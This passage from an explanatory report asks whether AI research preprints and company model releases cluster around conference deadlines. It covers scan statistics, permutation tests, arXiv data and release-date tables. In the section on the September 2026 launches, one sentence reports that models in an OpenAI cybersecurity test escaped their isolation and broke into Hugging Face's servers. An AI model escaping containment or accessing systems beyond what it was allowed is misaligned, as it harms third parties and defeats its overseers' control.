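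| CVPR | 17 November 2023, 15 November 2024, 16 November 2026 | 2 days |

CVPR, a computer vision conference, is almost useless for this purpose because its deadline hardly moves. NeurIPS and AAAI are much better. ACL's deadline moved furthest, but its 2026 date is less clear-cut because, according to ACL's *Main Conference*, authors could enter through a review cycle in October 2025 or another in January 2026. Some of them had therefore finished their papers months before the January deadline.

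A two-week change in a deadline is enough to distinguish its effect from that of the end of term if the deadline's effect is sharp, and it probably is. In the old NeurIPS receipts, submissions rose steeply in the final hours, and a few arrived after the deadline. If authors post a preprint as soon as they submit, the peak should be only a few days wide and should have come about two weeks earlier in 2026 than in 2024. A peak caused by the end of term should have come at the same time in both years.

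### How busy a week chance can produce

Whether announcements bunch at all is a separate question, which an analyst can answer without a conference calendar. Suppose the analyst's list averages 50 announcements a year, arriving independently at a steady rate. The chance of four or more in any particular week is only 1.7%, so someone who sees four in a week might conclude that something unusual has happened.

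But people picked out that week only after seeing that it was busy. The chance that at least one of the year's 52 calendar weeks contains four or more announcements is 58%. Even that is too low, since a burst can run from a Thursday to the following Wednesday. The test should use the busiest seven-day period starting at any time in the year.

Statisticians call the number of events in that busiest period the scan statistic, because they find it by sliding a window of fixed length along the whole record. Orford, in *The Analysis of Cosmic Ray Data*, recommends it for deciding whether a detector has picked up a real burst of particles. An exact calculation takes a lot of computing when the record is long, but Alm (1983), in *On the distributions of the scan statistics of a Poisson process*, found a simple approximation that is very accurate when the window is short compared with the record.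 Terranova, in *Peak finding through Scan Statistics*, gives it in a form equivalent to this:

*P(at least k) ≈ 1 − F(k − 1) · exp(−A)*

*A = λ(T − w) · p(k − 1) · (k − μ) / k*

The record has length *T*, the window has length *w*, and events average *λ* per day. A window contains *μ = λw* events on average. The chance of exactly *n* events in a given window is *p(n) = e^(−μ)·μⁿ / n!*, and *F(n)* is the chance of *n* or fewer.

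As the window slides forward, its count can reach *k* only if a new event enters when the window already holds *k* − 1, and *λ(T − w)·p(k − 1)* is the average number of times this happens. Some of these occasions belong to the same burst, as when an old event leaves the window and another enters soon afterwards. Multiplying by *(k − μ)/k* corrects for this. *F(k − 1)* is the chance that the window starts with fewer than *k* events.

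For four announcements in seven days, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The average number per window is *μ* = 50 × 7 / 365 = 0.959.
2. The chance of exactly three in a given window is *p(3)* = 0.0563, and the chance of three or fewer is *F(3)* = 0.983.
3. *λ(T − w)* is 50 × 358 / 365 = 49.04. Multiplied by 0.0563, this gives 2.76 occasions a year on which the count rises from three to four.
4. The correction for repeats is (4 − 0.959) / 4 = 0.760, so *A* = 2.76 × 0.760 = 2.10.
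5. The chance of never reaching four is 0.983 × *e*^(−2.10) = 0.12, which leaves 0.88 for reaching it at least once.

For five announcements, *p(4)* is 0.0135 and *A* comes to 0.535. The chance of never reaching five is then 0.997 × 0.586 = 0.58, so the chance of reaching it is 0.42. A longer approximation by the statistician Joseph Naus, which Terranova prefers for wide windows, gives 0.90 for four and 0.42 for five. (Orford's version of Alm's formula is off by one: it gives the chance of more than *n* events, although the label is "at least *n*".)

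| Announcements within some seven-day period | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 | 0.88 | Over 0.99 |
| At least 5 | 0.42 | Over 0.99 |
| At least 6 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| At least 7 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

On these assumptions, an ordinary year should include a week with four notable results, like the one in April 2022. Seven in a week would be surprising in any one year, but even without bunching, there is about a one in six chance of it happening at least once in a decade.

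The answer depends heavily on how strict the list is. With 25 announcements a year instead of 50, the chance of four in some week falls from 0.88 to 0.22. An analyst who saw the burst first could make it look ordinary or remarkable by changing the threshold for what counts as notable, so the list has to come first. The length of the window also has to be chosen in advance. Terranova warns that choosing the width and position of a region after looking at the data makes the usual significance level unreliable. After seeing four results in three days, an analyst can't justify a three-day window unless they had already chosen that length.

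The calculation also assumes a steady rate. If announcements became twice as frequent over the ten years, the later years would have more busy weeks for that reason alone. Terranova describes varying the width of the window so that it always contains the same expected share of the events. The window would be wider in the early years, when announcements were rare. An analyst can adjust for long-term growth this way, but should not adjust for every seasonal rise and fall, because that could remove the bunching the test is supposed to find.

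### The trap of many conferences

Linking a burst to one particular conference takes a lot of data. A list of 50 announcements a year has 250 entries after five years. About 10 of them would fall in the two weeks before each year's NeurIPS deadline by chance alone, and 15 or more would fall there 6% of the time, so the count would have to reach 16 to pass the usual 5% threshold. Even if the deadlines doubled the expected number, to about 19, the test would detect the effect only about four times in five. It would miss a 50% increase more often than not.

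Adding more conferences weakens the test, because almost any date is then close to some deadline. If ten conferences have evenly spaced deadlines, the two weeks before each one add up to 140 days, or 38% of the year. There is an 86% chance that at least one of four unrelated announcements would fall in those weeks. Including the two weeks after each deadline as well would cover 77% of the year.

The real calendar is just as crowded. ML Cloud keeps a list of conferences to avoid scheduling regular computer maintenance when researchers are working towards a deadline. The list has 14 deadlines for full papers in 2026, and ICML's deadline of 28 January makes 15. Some of the two-week periods overlap, but together they cover 147 days, or 40% of the year. The list also leaves out many language conferences. Their shared reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, ran cycles in January, March and May 2026,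 according to notices published with its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy*.

PaLM's announcement on 4 April 2022 matched no major conference deadline. In the 2026 calendar, the same date falls four days after the deadline for COLM, a newer conference on language models, so someone looking for a deadline to explain an announcement that day would find one.

An analyst who still wants to use all ten conferences has to compare the result with 38%, not with zero. If 45 out of 100 papers appeared in the two weeks before a deadline, that would not be strong support for the deadline theory, because chance alone would produce about 38, give or take five. Testing each conference separately is no safer, because 15 independent tests at the 5% level have a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive.

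It is better to name one or two conferences in advance and test only papers that could plausibly have been submitted there. Even then, the effects of nearby deadlines can be hard to separate. In 2025 the NeurIPS deadline was on 15 May, and *Conference dates* gives 19 May for EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. A peak in language model papers that week could be due to either.

### A permutation test

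A permutation test compares the real deadlines with the same deadlines assigned to the wrong years. If deadlines affect when researchers post their papers, the 2026 NeurIPS deadline should match a peak in 2026 papers better than it matches any peak in 2024 papers. The test needs only a spreadsheet or a short program.

1. Write down the rule for the list, the kind of date, the conferences and the window. The seven days after the deadline are a good window, since preprints should peak then. A window of exactly one week also contains the same number of weekdays every year.
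2. For each year, count the papers that first appeared in the window after that year's deadline. Divide by the year's total if the totals differ much, so that the largest year does not decide the result.
3. Add up the years. This is the real score.
4. Shuffle the deadlines among the years, so that 2024 might get the date from 2026, and work out the score again. Leave the papers where they are.
5. Repeat this for every possible arrangement, or for 10,000 random ones if there are too many.
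6. Find the share of all arrangements, including the real one, that score at least as high as the real one. This is the *p*-value. A small value means that the match between papers and deadlines would be unlikely if the deadlines made no difference.

Here is an example with invented counts for three NeurIPS deadlines, using a list with the same total each year.

| Window | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 | Papers in 2026 |
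|---|---|---|---|
| 23 to 29 May (after the 2024 deadline) | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| 16 to 22 May (after the 2025 deadline) | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| 7 to 13 May (after the 2026 deadline) | 8 | 9 | 15 |

The real score is 14 + 13 + 15 = 42. The five other ways to assign the windows to the years score 34, 32, 29, 27 and 26. The real arrangement has the highest score of the six, so the *p*-value is 1/6, or 0.17. With only three years, the *p*-value can't be lower than that, however strong the effect.

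Using more deadlines solves this. The four NeurIPS dates in the earlier table can be arranged in 24 ways, the three AAAI dates in three ways, because two of them are the same, and the two ACL dates in two ways. Shuffling the dates within each conference and adding the scores gives 24 × 3 × 2 = 144 arrangements, so the *p*-value could be as low as 0.007. ICLR, ICML and CVPR would also add arrangements, but they would add less information because their deadlines have moved by less than a week, so the windows for different years overlap.

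Because the papers stay in place, the test avoids several problems that would spoil a simpler one. A team that posts five papers on the same day still does so in every arrangement. If late May is busy every year, it is busy for the wrong deadlines as well as the right ones, so it gives the real arrangement no advantage. But the test assumes that the seasonal pattern stays roughly the same over the years. If researchers were gradually posting earlier in the spring for some other reason while NeurIPS also moved its deadline earlier, the deadline would wrongly appear to explain the change.

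A comparison group can reveal this. Contaldi separated mathematics and physics papers with no computer science listing from those with one. Few people who write papers without that listing submit to NeurIPS, so the same test should give those papers an unremarkable score. If they also seem to follow the NeurIPS deadline, something else is moving the dates in both groups.

The test works best with thousands of arXiv papers. A list of 50 notable announcements a year usually has only one in each seven-day window, so a single paper posted a day late can change the result.

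## What the data show for research papers

Several datasets show that researchers tend to submit conference papers just before the deadline. Submissions are private, so this rush produces a burst of announcements only if researchers post the same papers as preprints at about the same time. There is less evidence about preprints. In 2023, some of the largest spikes in preprints came at camera-ready deadlines, months after researchers had first submitted the papers.

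### The rush before the deadline

In 2007, the physicists Alfi, Parisi and Pietronero proposed that the chance of someone submitting on a given day is inversely proportional to the time left before the deadline. Under this rule, people are twice as likely to submit with five days left as with ten. The rule fitted data from a physics conference. Flandrin (2010), in *An Empirical Model for Electronic Submissions to Conferences*, tested it on seven signal-processing conferences and found a much stronger rush at the end. For the largest, ICASSP 2006, the physicists' forecasting method predicted just over a third of the actual number of submissions. One likely reason for the difference is that the physics conference required only a short abstract, while the others required three to five pages.

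Flandrin's own formula gives the share of papers that have arrived by day *t*:

*share = [1 − exp(−arctan(β(t − T)) − π/2)] / [1 − exp(−π)]*

*T* is the effective deadline, which Flandrin estimated from the data. It fell within two days of an official deadline. *β* measures how sharp the rush is, and half the papers have arrived by 1.31/*β* days before *T*. For ICASSP, *β* was 1.7, so the halfway point came about 18 hours before *T*. A week before *T*, only about 8% of the papers were in. Flandrin chose the formula because it fits well, and had no theory of behaviour to explain it.

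NeurIPS submissions followed a similar curve. For *Conference submission times*, Iain Murray used receipts that authors had forwarded to him from the conferences of 2003 to 2008. Each receipt had a submission number and a time. The numbers rose as papers came in, so a modest collection of receipts was enough to trace the whole curve. The curve doesn't give exact shares, because the numbering did not always start at 1. It also uses the time of each paper's first upload, so some authors who later replaced a draft finished even later than the curve suggests.

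Three of Flandrin's conferences announced, shortly before their deadlines, extensions of a few days or a week. Submissions paused, and the rush came at the new deadline. This is good evidence that the deadline causes the rush, because the season and the research had not changed. The extensions also brought in few extra papers. Flandrin's formula, fitted to the submissions received up to a week before the original deadline, predicted the final total at each of the three conferences to within about 4%.

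### Computing use before deadlines

If researchers run more experiments as a deadline approaches, their computers should use more electricity. In *A Green(er) World for A.I*, Zhao, Frey and colleagues (2023) compared the number of AI conference deadlines in each month of 2020 and 2021 with that month's power use at the MIT SuperCloud, a large shared computing system.

Power use rose in the spring of 2020, ahead of a cluster of deadlines in July. But it also rose and fell with the outdoor temperature, because cooling takes more power in warm weather. Power use rose again from January or February 2021, before another cluster of deadlines. This rise is harder to explain by the weather, because power use went well above its level a year earlier although temperatures were similar.

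Zhao and colleagues describe the deadlines as the only known difference between the two periods, but universities sent most people home in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The list of deadlines is also a poor guide to when researchers were busiest. It covers 42 conferences but omits ICML, CVPR and ACL, and it gives a small specialist meeting as much weight as NeurIPS. Zhao and colleagues say their comparison does not establish a definite link. Daily records of the processor time that AI jobs used would be much better evidence, since cooling would not affect them.

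So it remains unclear whether a deadline makes researchers do more work or only makes them finish it on a particular day.

### When preprints appear

Computer science submissions to arXiv were seasonal long before most computer scientists posted their conference papers there. *Scienceography* (Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yan, 2012) covers 26,057 computer science papers from 1993 to April 2011. The busiest months were June and September, with a lull in July and August. Mathematicians posted most in October and November.

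NeurIPS papers are very unlikely to have caused the June peak, even though the conference's deadline was then in early June. Sutton and Gong found that fewer than 1% of papers from leading computer science conferences were on arXiv in 2007. The end of the academic year is a more likely explanation, although Cormode and colleagues left the question open.

They did find a sign of conferences in the lengths of the same papers. Computer science papers had peaks at 5, 8, 10 and 12 pages, which were all page limits at various conferences, while mathematics papers had a single broad peak at around 10 pages. Many computer scientists were therefore probably posting papers they had written for a conference, even if they did not post them at the deadline.

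More recent monthly counts are similarly weak evidence. Contaldi modelled arXiv's growth and found that, in every group of papers he tested except statistics, a separate adjustment for each month fitted better than a smooth seasonal curve. Submissions in those groups therefore jump from month to month instead of rising and falling gently over the year. But the groups include fields where researchers publish mainly in journals, so the jumps alone don't show that conferences are responsible.

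Sutton and Gong found that by 2017, 23% of papers from the leading conferences were on arXiv, and 56% of those were posted before their authors heard whether the conference would accept them. The practice varied greatly between conferences.

| Conference in 2017 | Main subject | Accepted papers | Share on arXiv | Share on arXiv before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOC | Theoretical computer science | 98 | 64% | 50% |
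| ICML | Machine learning | 427 | 65% | 48% |
| EMNLP | Language processing | 303 | 41% | 15% |
| AAAI | AI in general | 661 | 25% | 12% |
| ACL | Language processing | 290 | 46% | 9% |
| SIGIR | Information retrieval | 77 | 21% | 0% |

Conference rules explain some of the variation. SIGIR discouraged authors from posting during review, and none of its accepted papers appeared on arXiv before the decision. AAAI made the same request with much less success, apparently because many authors didn't know about it. ACL required authors to declare any preprint at submission, and it rejected papers with undeclared ones. About 80% of the ACL papers on arXiv appeared only after the decision, compared with 27% of those from ICML.

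An ICML deadline could therefore produce a large peak in preprints, while an ACL deadline in the same period could produce almost none, with ACL's peak coming after the decision instead. We can't tell from these figures how high or narrow either peak was, because "before the decision" covers the whole review period and everything earlier.

### The spikes of 2023

Zhang, Kostikova and colleagues (2023), of the research group NLLG, collected 47,331 arXiv papers on AI and related subjects from January to September 2023. They dated each paper by its first version, which avoids the revision problem that misled Woit. The weekly count of vision papers jumped in nearly every month, often in the third week. The counts of language and machine learning papers rose sharply in May.

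To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues searched the comments that authors attach to their papers, where they often name the conference that accepted the work. In the week of CVPR's camera-ready deadline in March, 194 of 613 vision papers (31.6%) mentioned acceptance at CVPR. In the week of 21 to 27 May, which included ACL's camera-ready deadline, 238 of 964 language papers (24.7%) mentioned ACL.

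Vision papers made up 27.7% of the collection, or about 336 a week. The March week had 277 more than that, and the CVPR papers equal 70% of this excess. Language papers made up 16% of the collection, or about 194 a week. The May week had 964, about five times the average, and the ACL papers equal only 31% of the excess. That figure is probably too low, because 438 of the 964 papers had no comments. If ACL papers were as common among those as among the rest, they would equal 57% of the excess.

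The ACL anonymity period may explain much of the remainder. EMNLP took submissions in June under the same rule, so anyone aiming for it had to post a preprint by late May or wait. Zhang and colleagues suggest this cause, and 44 papers from the May week mentioned EMNLP. The NeurIPS deadline was also the week before, on 17 May.

The May spike therefore combined work from very different times. The ACL papers had been submitted in January, while many authors aiming for EMNLP were still finishing theirs. Five times the usual number of language papers appeared on arXiv that week, but this was a poor measure of how much research people had done in May.

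Deadlines can also make a topic look as if it is taking off. The share of papers that mentioned large language models in the title or abstract rose from under 2% in January to nearly 17.5% in late May, but had fallen to just under 15% by late September. Interest had clearly grown a lot over the year, but extending the trend from January to May would have given a far higher figure for the autumn.

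### A test on 40 prominent papers

Most of the papers in these spikes attracted little attention, but prominent work may bunch too. Of the 40 top papers that Zhang and colleagues identified from citation counts, 11 first appeared on arXiv in the four weeks from 7 May to 3 June.

The four weeks make up 28 of the list's 273 days, so an even spread would put 4.1 papers in them. The binomial probability of 11 or more is 0.0018, but that applies to four weeks chosen in advance, and these were picked because they were the busiest. The list covers 36 overlapping periods of four calendar weeks, and the chance that at least one of them would contain 11 or more papers is about 0.05, or higher if the length of the period was also chosen afterwards.

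The NeurIPS deadline fell near the middle of the period. The table shows when each paper appeared and where it ended up.

| Paper | Subject | First on arXiv | Days from NeurIPS deadline | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | A language model for programming | 9 May | −8 | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* |
| ImageBind | Linking images, sound and other data | 9 May | −8 | CVPR 2023 |
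| InstructBLIP | Following instructions about pictures | 11 May | −6 | NeurIPS 2023 |
| PaLM 2 | A Google language model | 17 May | 0 | Company report |
| Tree of Thoughts | Exploring several lines of reasoning | 17 May | 0 | NeurIPS 2023 |
| QLoRA | Adapting language models cheaply | 23 May | +6 | NeurIPS 2023 |
| Voyager | An AI agent that plays Minecraft | 25 May | +8 | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* |
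| Direct Preference Optimization | Training models on human preferences | 29 May | +12 | NeurIPS 2023 |
| Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators | Bias when models grade answers | 29 May | +12 | ACL 2024 |
| Let's Verify Step by Step | Checking each step of a solution | 31 May | +14 | ICLR 2024 |
| RefinedWeb | Filtered web text for training | 1 June | +15 | NeurIPS 2023, datasets track |

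Three papers came out before the deadline, two on the day and six afterwards. At least three of the 11 have a better explanation for their timing than the main NeurIPS deadline. CVPR had already accepted ImageBind, Google had launched PaLM 2 at its developer conference a week before its report appeared, and the NeurIPS datasets track had its own deadline on 7 June.

The data don't support the simplest version of the deadline theory, that preprints peak just after submission. Only one of the 40 papers, QLoRA, appeared in the seven days after the deadline, which is the number expected by chance.

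A looser version of the deadline explanation fits the data better. Eight of the 40 papers appeared at NeurIPS 2023, including its datasets track, and five of those eight came out in the four-week period, compared with 0.8 expected from an even spread. Of the other 32 papers, six came out in the period, compared with an expected 3.3. The chance of six or more is 0.10, so the burst is unremarkable without the NeurIPS papers. Some of the six may also have been rejected NeurIPS submissions, which would strengthen the link to the conference. This comparison can't confirm the link because it uses a period that already stood out, but it is a reason to test the same idea on other years.

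### Busy weeks have room for more hits

Another problem with expecting an even spread is that prominent papers should be more common in weeks when researchers post more papers of every kind. The way Zhang and colleagues ranked the papers makes this effect easy to see.

To avoid favouring older papers, they gave each paper a score based on how far its citations were above the average for papers from the same week:

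*z = (citations − weekly average) / weekly standard deviation*

They calculated this for all seven ways of dividing the calendar into weeks, took the average, and subtracted a penalty if the seven scores varied a lot.

For a single division into weeks, the squares of all the scores in a week add up to the number of papers in it, which follows from the definition of the standard deviation. An average week had 1,214 papers. The GPT-4 report scored 35.1, or 1,232 when squared, so it accounted for practically the whole total for its week. No other paper from that week reached the score of about 10.8 needed to make the list.

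Several hits in the same week lower one another's scores, so the ranking tends to hide very short bursts. A week with twice as many papers also has room for about twice as many hits, so the four weeks' share of hits should be compared with their share of all papers, which was more than their 10% share of the days.

For language papers, the correction removes the excess. The busiest week, 21 to 27 May, had nearly 13% of the language papers from the nine months. If the other three weeks were ordinary, the four together had about 20%. The top 40 includes 21 language papers, so we would expect about four from those weeks, and there were five. The busiest week's 964 language papers included many from ACL and probably many that authors had hurried out before the anonymity period, but none made the top 40.

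The remaining excess comes from a handful of papers in other categories. For example, three of the list's five machine learning papers fall in the four weeks. The ranking method may also have added slightly to the excess. Feldman and colleagues found that papers that appeared no later than 28 days after a conference deadline were cited more than those that appeared later. For NeurIPS 2023, that cut-off would be 14 June, and the whole four-week period falls on or before that date.

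In the next four weeks, from 4 June to 1 July, only one paper on the list appeared, compared with the four expected from an even spread. The eight weeks from 7 May produced 12 prominent papers, compared with an expected 8.2, and the chance of 12 or more under an even spread is about 0.10. We would expect this pattern if the deadline had brought some papers forward from June, but the numbers are too small to rule out luck. Someone who waited until July to judge the pace would have seen a much smaller spring increase.

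### What has changed since 2023

Submissions to NeurIPS's main programme rose 75% between 2023 and 2025, from 12,343 to 21,575. At Contaldi's growth rate of 24% a year, the number of computer science papers on arXiv would rise 54% in two years. If NeurIPS authors still post preprints at the same times as in 2023, the peak around the deadline should now stand out slightly more from the background.

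The May peak in language papers has probably shrunk relative to the number of papers, because ACL no longer has an anonymity period. Camera-ready deadlines should still produce spikes, since some authors will prefer to wait for acceptance before posting.

arXiv's categories may also be harder to compare across years. The Insider (2026) reports that arXiv's AI section grew more than sixfold in two years, while other sections doubled. Contaldi's counts include every paper that lists the AI category, and their total for January to September only doubled over two years. Part of the gap may come from authors choosing AI as the main category for papers they would once have filed elsewhere. Counting several related categories together is therefore a safer way to compare deadline peaks across years.

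The largest change is arXiv's new cap of two papers a month. arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and nearly twice as many in September 2026, which led to almost 9,000 support requests. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap. AI tools had removed the practical limit on how many papers one person could write, and arXiv wanted time to improve its moderation.

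arXiv counts a paper only against the person who uploads it, according to The Insider, so co-authors keep their own allowance. Papers that moderators reject count too, but papers that authors withdraw before publication do not. A separate rule, in force since 2024, prevents anyone from having more than three papers waiting for moderation at once.

The new limit had little visible effect at first. By 23 October, arXiv had received 31,672 papers that month, more than the 27,692 it received in all of October 2025. Contaldi had expected this in mathematics, where most of the growth came from more people each writing one or two papers. In September, 23.5% of mathematics papers had an author who appeared on at least three papers that month. The limit could have delayed only those papers, and many would have avoided the delay because different co-authors could upload them.

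The limit matters more to someone who leads several small projects and uploads all the papers personally. CVPR's deadline on 16 November 2026 was among the first under the new rule. A researcher with three papers and no co-author to upload one had to wait until 1 December to post the third, too late for a test that counts papers in the seven days after the deadline. If many people are in this position, the peaks at mid-month deadlines will look smaller and new ones will appear at the start of the following month, even though researchers are finishing their papers at the same time as before.

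## What the data show for company model releases

A company can release a new AI model whenever it likes, so conference deadlines should matter less for frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) than for research papers. Release dates in 2025 and 2026 support this. On several days in those years, though, rival companies launched models within hours of each other, and the reasons are harder to establish.

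### Flagship releases and conference deadlines

In both years, ICML stopped taking papers in late January, NeurIPS in May and ICLR in late September (on the 24th in 2025). ICML has set its next deadline for 22 January 2027.

The table compares these deadlines with the flagship releases of OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from January 2025 to November 2026. A model is on the list if it was its maker's most capable general-purpose model on general sale when it came out. This rule excludes cheaper versions, models for one purpose such as coding, and previews. (OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a research preview from February 2025, is missing for that reason.)

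Most of the Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), but those before August 2025 come from systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*. Epoch AI gives the date for Claude Fable 5.2. The OpenAI dates come from endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a list that volunteers maintain.

| Release date | Model | Company | Days since the last deadline | Days until the next deadline |
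|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 25 | 80 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 76 | 29 |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 7 | 125 |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 82 | 50 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 84 | 48 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 5 | 121 |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 49 | 77 |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 61 | 65 |
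| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 78 | 48 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 8 | 90 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 36 | 62 |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 78 | 20 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 85 | 13 |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 22 | 120 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 34 | 108 |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 64 | 78 |
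| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 118 | 24 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 120 | 22 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 45 | 74 |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 53 | 66 |

Only one of the 20 models, GPT-5.5, came out in the two weeks before a deadline. Those weeks make up 84 of the period's 699 days, so we would expect 2.4 releases in them by chance. One or none would fall there by chance 29% of the time, so the low count doesn't show that companies avoid deadlines. But it is evidence against a strong tendency to release models just before them, because if deadlines doubled the share of releases in those weeks, one or none would fall there only about 3% of the time. Three models came out in the two weeks after a deadline, which is also close to the expected 2.4.

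The result is much the same when the list also includes the two companies' cheaper general-purpose models, but not chat-only versions. Of the 34 launches on this longer list, three came in the two weeks before a deadline, compared with the four expected by chance.

Twenty releases are too few to reveal a small effect, and the calculation treats them as independent, which they are not if companies react to each other. Choosing which releases to list also took some judgement. Anthropic's Opus models usually rank above its Sonnet models, but Sonnet 4.5 is included because it scored 77.2% on a common coding test, compared with 74.5% for Opus 4.1.

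Google's dates are less precise, because Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the day the company published or last updated each model's documentation. Its entry for Gemini 4 Argon is dated 13 October 2026, 101 days before the next ICML deadline. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced the previous generation on 18 November 2025, 71 days before a deadline. Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, 40 days before that year's NeurIPS deadline, and Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, 28 days before the next one. None of these four dates falls in the two-week windows.

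### How many close launches to expect

If conferences don't determine when companies release models, competition might. A company may hurry a launch to get ahead of a competitor, or respond to a competitor's launch with one of its own.

In the table, Anthropic and OpenAI twice released flagships within two days of each other, in August 2025 and September 2026. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because there are 99 ways to pair one of Anthropic's 11 releases with one of OpenAI's nine. Two random dates in the period have about a 0.7% chance of falling that close together, so chance alone would produce 0.7 such pairs on average, and two or more about 16% of the time.

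Launches on exactly the same day are better evidence. Adding OpenAI's coding models to the longer list gives 18 launch dates for Anthropic and 22 for OpenAI, and three of them coincide:

- On 5 August 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download.
- On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.
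- On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Some shared dates are likely because companies rarely launch models at weekends. Anthropic has also favoured Tuesdays, and OpenAI Thursdays. Given each company's mix of weekdays, chance would produce about 0.9 shared dates on average, and three or more about 6% of the time. Leaving out the coding models removes the February pair, which leaves two shared dates. Chance would produce two or more about 15% of the time.

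The release dates are some evidence that companies time their launches against each other, but not enough to establish it. Evidence about what each company knew and intended would be more useful.

### What is known about the close launches

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November. According to press reports, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then declared a "code red" in an internal memo and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3. The company said that the memo had helped but that the model had been in development for many months. A rival's success may therefore have affected the effort behind the launch, and perhaps shifted its date by some weeks, but it cannot have caused most of the work.

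Less is known about why Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both launched on 5 February 2026. Both were aimed at programmers, so each company had an obvious reason not to let the other launch alone that day. But the release logs give only dates, so any plan to coincide is an inference. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), developers could not build GPT-5.3-Codex into their own software until 24 February, so dating the models by that kind of access would put them 19 days apart.

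Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all released models in one week in early September 2026, according to The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026). Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September and called it and its restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work. Google's documentation for Gemini 3.8 Flash is dated 2 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and called it the world's smartest model (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

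Besides the race the headline describes, a shared delay could also explain why the companies' releases came close together. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both briefly paused work on new systems after security incidents in July. In OpenAI's case, models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolation and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Companies that pause and restart at about the same time may well finish at about the same time, even if neither is responding to the other. This explanation is also an inference, and it doesn't account for Google or Meta.

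Anthropic and OpenAI launched models within hours of each other on 22 September. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic went first and OpenAI "followed shortly after". Both companies were selling cheaper models that came close to their flagships, and both faced pressure from low-cost Chinese competitors. OpenAI claimed that its models were substantially better than Anthropic's top ones. It may have moved its announcement by hours or days to answer Anthropic's, but it almost certainly had its two models, Sol and Luna, ready beforehand. They were smaller versions of a flagship that had been on sale for 19 days, so they were probably due soon anyway.

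The launches also came three days before ICLR's deadline, but the deadline is a weak explanation for their timing, because a company gains nothing by releasing a cheaper commercial model before researchers submit their papers.

OpenAI and Anthropic launched products on the same day again on 7 October. The Chinese business report *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新* (吕, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave GPT-6 an interface that builds charts, forms and small tools for the user, while Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, a small model priced up to 90% below its predecessor. These products hardly compete with each other, so it would be odd if either company had chosen the date mainly to spoil the other's news. Chance is a reasonable explanation.

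### Government approval as a shared cause

One burst of releases in 2026 had a partly known cause. News Anyway reported that several AI companies released products within about 72 hours in the week of 6 July. OpenAI launched a voice model on 8 July and the GPT-5.6 family on 9 July. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 the same week.

GPT-5.6 was already in limited preview before that week. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced the preview on 26 June and promised wider access later. The wait was for US government approval, according to the headline of Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. The date of the general release therefore depended at least partly on officials.

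Anthropic's schedule also depended on the US government that summer. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after launch, because of an export-control order. On 26 June, the day OpenAI began its preview, the government allowed some approved American organisations to use Fable 5's sister model, Mythos 5, according to systems-analysis.ru. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 the same day.

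When several companies are waiting for permission from the same government, its decisions can allow them all to release models at once. The burst would look like a race, although the companies had finished the models earlier. One regulator's timetable could cause more bunching than all the conferences combined, because companies have to obey an export ban but can ignore a conference deadline.

Rivals could also have known in advance when GPT-5.6 would launch. The title of a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, gave the launch time as 9 July at 10 a.m. Pacific time. A competitor with a finished model could have used such notice to launch first or to wait for a quieter week. Grok 4.5 came out the day before GPT-5.6, but there is no direct evidence that SpaceXAI chose that date in order to launch first.

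### Product events, holidays and share offerings

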